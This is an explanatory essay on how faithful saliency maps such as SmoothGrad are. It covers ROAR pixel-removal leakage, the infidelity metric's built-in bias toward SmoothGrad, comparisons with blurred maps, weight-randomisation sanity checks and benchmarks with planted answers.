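A less visible way of filling the holes left by removed pixels reversed the ranking of the methods based on Integrated Gradients. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. Solving the equations for all missing pixels together fills even large holes, and a little random noise hides the exact pattern. When the most important pixels were removed first, SmoothGrad ranked last with grey filling but first with the new filling, where it was followed by plain Integrated Gradients, the squared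 version and the variance version.

Leakage appears to have distorted the original results. A mask that reveals the class raises accuracy whichever pixels the test removes, which makes a method look bad when the test removes the most important pixels and good when it removes the least important ones. With grey filling, SmoothGrad was the worst of the four methods when the most important pixels were removed and the best when the least important were. Across all eight methods that Rong and colleagues compared, the rankings from the two removal orders had a correlation of −0.01. The new filling raised this to 0.61. It also made retraining nearly unnecessary, because rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. Skipping retraining cut the computing time by about 99 per cent.

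Leakage can explain why plain SmoothGrad did badly in ROAR, but not why the squared versions did well. A visible mask can only raise the retrained network's accuracy, yet accuracy on Food-101 was just 8 per cent after removing the pixels SmoothGrad-Squared chose. The reversal is also incomplete, since the squared version of Guided BackProp stayed among the best methods with the new filling. The two studies used images of different sizes and removed different shares of the pixels. Together they do not establish whether plain or squared averaging identifies the more important pixels.

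Later work has focused on preventing the mask from revealing the image's class. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) chooses which patches to delete without regard to the image or its class, so the mutual information between class and mask, I(C; M), is exactly zero. It also matches the images used for training and testing. More recent results for noise-based maps still depend on the test. SmoothGrad came last when Myana and colleagues revealed pixels in order of importance, but it beat the raw gradient on infidelity in Satkiewicz and colleagues' comparison.

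### A score that SmoothGrad wins by construction

Infidelity, the squared error in predicting how the output changes, needs no retraining. Yeh and colleagues define it for a map φ and a random change δ as

E[(δ·φ − (f(x) − f(x − δ)))²].

The person running the test chooses the distribution of δ. Suppose it is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel. To find the map with the lowest possible infidelity, set the derivative with respect to φ to zero:

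E[δδᵀ] φ = E[δ (f(x) − f(x − δ))].

The left side is σ²φ. On the right, the f(x) term vanishes because δ averages to zero. Writing z for −δ gives

φ = E[z f(x + z)] / σ²,

which is the averaged gradient, by the same lemma that made SmoothGrad equal to C-LIME. Yeh and colleagues derive the best map for any distribution of changes and call the result "reminiscent of SmoothGrad". For Gaussian changes centred on the input, it is SmoothGrad exactly. Since the measure is quadratic in φ, every other map scores

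infidelity(φ) = infidelity(SmoothGrad) + σ² ‖φ − SmoothGrad‖².

A test that uses the same noise as SmoothGrad ranks maps by their distance from the SmoothGrad map. No map can score better than SmoothGrad on this test, whatever the network does, unless SmoothGrad was averaged over too few noise draws and so contains random error.

For the function f = 0.1x₂ + sin(10x₁), SmoothGrad misses the importance of x₁ at σ = 0.5. The table compares SmoothGrad's squared error at x₁ = x₂ = 0 with the errors of the raw gradient and a blank map that scores both inputs at zero.

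| Map | Gaussian changes, σ = 0.5 | Moving only x₁, by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, (0.00004, 0.1) | 0.5000 | 0.71 |
| Raw gradient, (10, 0.1) | 25.5 | 0.025 |
| Blank map, (0, 0) | 0.5025 | 0.71 |

In the Gaussian test, SmoothGrad beats the raw gradient by a factor of 51, but the blank map does about as well. Neither predicts anything useful about x₁. They score well because the raw gradient predicts enormous changes that never happen, and squared error penalizes those predictions more than a prediction of no change. For the smaller step in x₁, though, the raw gradient's error is 28 times smaller than SmoothGrad's. Anyone who reports infidelity should include a blank map, so that readers can tell how much of an improvement comes from smaller attribution scores alone.

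Yeh and colleagues did not test this exactly circular version, but their results fit the same pattern. In one test on handwritten digits, they moved the image to a reference with Gaussian noise added, and SmoothGrad cut the raw gradient's infidelity by 55 per cent, from 4.12 to 1.84. In another, they removed square patches, and SmoothGrad cut infidelity by 21 per cent, from 2.38 to 1.89. They also multiplied the maps by the input in the second test, so the type of change may not be the only reason for the difference. With square patches on ImageNet, SmoothGrad halved max-sensitivity, from 1.16 to 0.59, but only cut infidelity from 0.25 to 0.24. Guided BackProp had a lower infidelity of 0.15 on the same test, even though its maps hardly depend on the network's weights.

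They also proved that smoothing lowers infidelity under certain conditions. Let C₁ be the variation in the network's response across the noisy neighbourhood, divided by the error of nearby explanations in predicting the response at the input. Their bound multiplies the average infidelity of those nearby explanations by

C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁),

where C₂ is below 1 if the nearby explanations' errors partly cancel. The theorem allows C₁ up to 1/√2, but the factor is negative for any C₁ above 1/4, so the guarantee applies only below that. In other words, smoothing helps when the explanation fluctuates much more than the response it should predict. That is the situation in the ripple example, and the theorem gives researchers something to measure before they assume that a real network is similar.

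### Blurring the map instead

SmoothGrad smooths a map by averaging gradients over different brightness values at the same pixel, but one can also compute a single map without noise and blur it, averaging each pixel's score with those of its neighbours. Blurring uses no further information about the network, so if it brings the same improvement, the evidence for noise averaging is weak.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, compared blurring with SmoothGrad on the same kind of four-photograph grid that Wróbel and colleagues later used to test DAVE. They blurred maps from Integrated Gradients and from input times gradient, with a standard deviation of about 32 pixels on a grid 448 pixels wide. For SmoothGrad, they used 15 noisy copies and the best of several noise levels between 1 and 30 per cent. The blurred maps located the right photograph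 significantly better in three of the four combinations of method and network, all except input times gradient on ResNet18, and took a fraction of the computation.

Blurring also made different methods agree more closely. On VGG11, it raised the correlation between the localisation scores of Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients from 0.34 to 0.80.

Rao and colleagues showed a limit of these results with a second test. They rebuilt each network so that the score for one photograph could not depend on the other three, which made any attribution outside the correct quarter certainly wrong. Gradients passed almost perfectly, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. Blurring, which had improved localisation in the first test, made the maps slightly worse in this one because it spread attribution across the borders to pixels that could not have affected the score.

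RISE, which uses random masks, also had trouble with the disconnected photographs. Its maps were good for about half the images and noisy for the rest. A pixel that has no effect still shares many masks with pixels that matter, and with 1,000 masks the credit it gets from them by accident doesn't average out completely.

But blurring can do more than make a map look smoother. In a ReLU network, input times gradient summed over all the pixels gives the output, apart from the constant terms. If two neighbouring pixels contribute +5.0 and −4.9, each looks important alone, but together they contribute only 0.1. A blurred map shows this combined contribution, which is the right measure of what a region does. Blurring did not help input times gradient on a VGG11 with batch normalisation, which recentres activations inside the network. Rao and colleagues think this recentring scrambles the signs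 of the contributions.

Blurring fails on a linear network that detects fine stripes, with weights that alternate between +1 and −1 from one pixel to the next. The raw gradient and SmoothGrad both return these weights exactly, while a wide blur averages them to almost zero. The blurred map correctly shows that brightening the whole region has no effect, but it hides the network's strong response to stripes. If SmoothGrad outperformed a blurred map on a case like this, that would be evidence of faithfulness, because spatial smoothness could not produce the advantage.

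### Random weights and shifted inputs

A map that describes what a network has learned should change when random weights replace the learned ones. Raw gradients pass this test and Guided BackProp fails it, while Adebayo and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients falls in between. They randomised the weights gradually, starting with the layer nearest the output. The ranking of the signed Integrated Gradients scores lost all resemblance to the original almost immediately, but with absolute values the bird in the picture was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the input, and methods that do this reproduce part of the picture whatever the network computes.

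Absolute values have a similar effect on SmoothGrad. Yeh and colleagues randomised only the last layer of a ResNet-50 and calculated rank correlations between the maps before and after. The correlation was 0.17 with signs and 0.57 without for the raw gradient, and 0.10 with signs and 0.62 without for SmoothGrad. Much of what a user sees in the usual unsigned SmoothGrad map therefore does not depend on how the last layer turns features into classes.

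Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95 per cent of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about what makes a digit a zero. The raw gradient and SmoothGrad maps both changed substantially, so SmoothGrad passed this test too.

Passing the weight-randomisation test doesn't prove much, because a picture of fresh random noise would also change every time someone replaced the weights. *Investigating sanity checks* (2021) suggests that random weights can make the network's function rougher and its gradients noisier, so a map may change because of the added roughness. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. Guided BackProp also passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one was relevant to the label. At a minimum, noise-averaged maps from different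 random draws on the trained network should agree with each other much better than they agree with maps from a randomised network.

The opposite check changes something that should make no difference. Kindermans and colleagues, for example, shifted the numerical coding of the pixels. Take f = x₁ + x₂ for one white pixel and one black pixel, coded as (1, 0). Input times gradient is (1, 0), which gives all the attribution to the white pixel. If we code the same pixels as (0, −1) and add 2 to the output, the network computes the same answer, but input times gradient becomes (0, −1), which moves all the attribution to the black pixel. Adding zero-mean noise to the inputs and averaging the results gives the same two maps in expectation, however many noisy copies we use.

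In an extreme case, Kindermans and colleagues chose a shift shaped like a hand-drawn cat so that the cat would appear in the explanation of a handwritten digit.

### Networks with a planted answer

The most direct check uses a network whose workings we already know. Designing the training data doesn't guarantee that we know how the network uses it, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *AttributionLab*. They trained a network on pictures with one shape in the centre and another at the edge, where either shape was enough to identify the class. The network classified these pictures perfectly, but did no better than guessing when shown only the central shapes. An explanation that highlighted both shapes would therefore have misdescribed the network, even though it matched what the designers intended.

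They therefore set the weights by hand. Their main network, which has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, counts the pixels in each of several exact colours and returns the most common colour. Every pixel in one of those colours matters equally, and the background does not matter. In a second version, extra channels respond unpredictably to any other colour, as a trained network may to unfamiliar images.

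This allowed Zhang and colleagues to check three common tests. They ranked attribution methods by how well each matched the known answer, then compared that ranking with the one each test produced. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Test | Without unpredictable responses | With unpredictable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion: add pixels in order of importance | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion: remove pixels in order of importance | 0.61 | 0.47 |
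| Sensitivity-N: predict the effect of removing random pixels | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity-N, which doesn't use the map to choose the pixels, agreed best with the truth in both versions. Insertion was almost useless in the second version, which is a reason to be careful with rankings based on it, including Myana and colleagues' low score for SmoothGrad.

We can also work out what SmoothGrad would do from the design of the colour detector. For a single brightness value N, the detector computes max(0, 1 − |x − N|), a triangle with its peak at N. The slope is +1 just below the peak and −1 just above it, so the average over symmetric noise is zero for every σ, and plain SmoothGrad would score the relevant pixels as irrelevant. Squared slopes do not cancel, but with three colour values per pixel and noise of 10 per cent, only about five noisy copies in a million would stay close enough to the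 exact colour to activate the detector. A squared map from 50 copies would therefore almost certainly be blank. Trained networks rarely depend on one exact shade, so this case is unusually hard for noise averaging, but it shows how a known answer can help us detect that σ is too large when we can't tell from the map alone.

Yeh and colleagues tested whether better scores helped people by using classifiers for which the right explanation was known. They trained two classifiers on pictures with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other. One relied on the image, and the other relied on the caption because its training images were often wrong. Sixteen people looked at the maps and guessed which half each classifier used. SmoothGrad lowered the raw gradient's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but correct guesses rose only from 47 to 50 per cent, which is one more correct answer out of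 32 and no better than chance. A map designed to predict the effect of changing one half of the picture reached 88 per cent, but it had an advantage because it measured exactly what participants were asked to judge.

Planted answers can also work in trained networks, if the network clearly uses what was planted. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) trains a network to respond to a hidden trigger, then removes pixels from an image containing the trigger by replacing them with the same pixels from the clean original. This leaves no grey patch for the network to respond to, so it also avoids most of the leakage that Rong and colleagues found.

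### A procedure, applied to SmoothGrad

No single test shows whether an explanation is faithful or only smoother, but a combination of tests can. For each of seven steps, the table lists the result that would suggest smoothing alone and the evidence on SmoothGrad.

| Step | Result that would show only smoothing | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Name the function being explained | The map fits an averaged model that nobody uses, and not the network in use | It is the exact gradient of the smoothed model |
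| Sweep σ | Stability rises with σ, but predictions about the original network do not improve | Bansal and colleagues found that maps of ordinary classifiers changed a great deal with σ |
| Compare with a blurred ordinary map | The blurred map does as well or better | Blurring won three of four comparisons by Rao and colleagues |
| Compare with a random network | The map stays much the same when random weights replace the learned ones | Correlation of 0.10 with signs and 0.62 without, according to Yeh and colleagues |
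| Intervene on the unsmoothed network | The map is steadier but predicts the effects of changes no better | On ResNet50, Satkiewicz and colleagues found infidelity a fifth lower and sensitivity a third lower |
| Use test noise unlike the smoothing noise | The advantage disappears under other kinds of change | With square patches on ImageNet, infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24 |
| Search for the worst changes | Predictions are good on average but fail badly for some small changes | Probably a weakness |

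Intervention tests give the strongest evidence because they use the network whose prediction someone wants explained. In these tests, SmoothGrad improves explanations slightly beyond making them smoother. SoftPullback did far better than SmoothGrad in the ResNet50 test, which changed whole patches, so its design did not favour Gaussian averaging. For locating objects, noise-averaged maps have not yet outperformed blurred maps by enough to justify the extra computation on most of the networks that Rao and colleagues tried.

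The last step needs a deliberate search because random changes are a weak test in high dimensions, as they were for masks on a network's internal parts. Suppose the network is linear near the input, with gradient g, and the map is φ. For a change δ, the map's prediction is wrong by δ·(φ − g). If δ has length r and points in a random direction in the space of d input values, the error is typically r‖φ − g‖/√d. If δ has the same length but points along φ − g, the error is r‖φ − g‖. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the error along φ − g is 388 times the typical error in a random direction.

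SmoothGrad may well do badly in such a search because averaging cancels the steep slopes that an attacker would follow. A smoothed map can therefore make a vulnerable network look robust. Researchers should set a limit on the size of the changes before they search, because any map that assigns one number to each pixel will fail if the changes are large enough.
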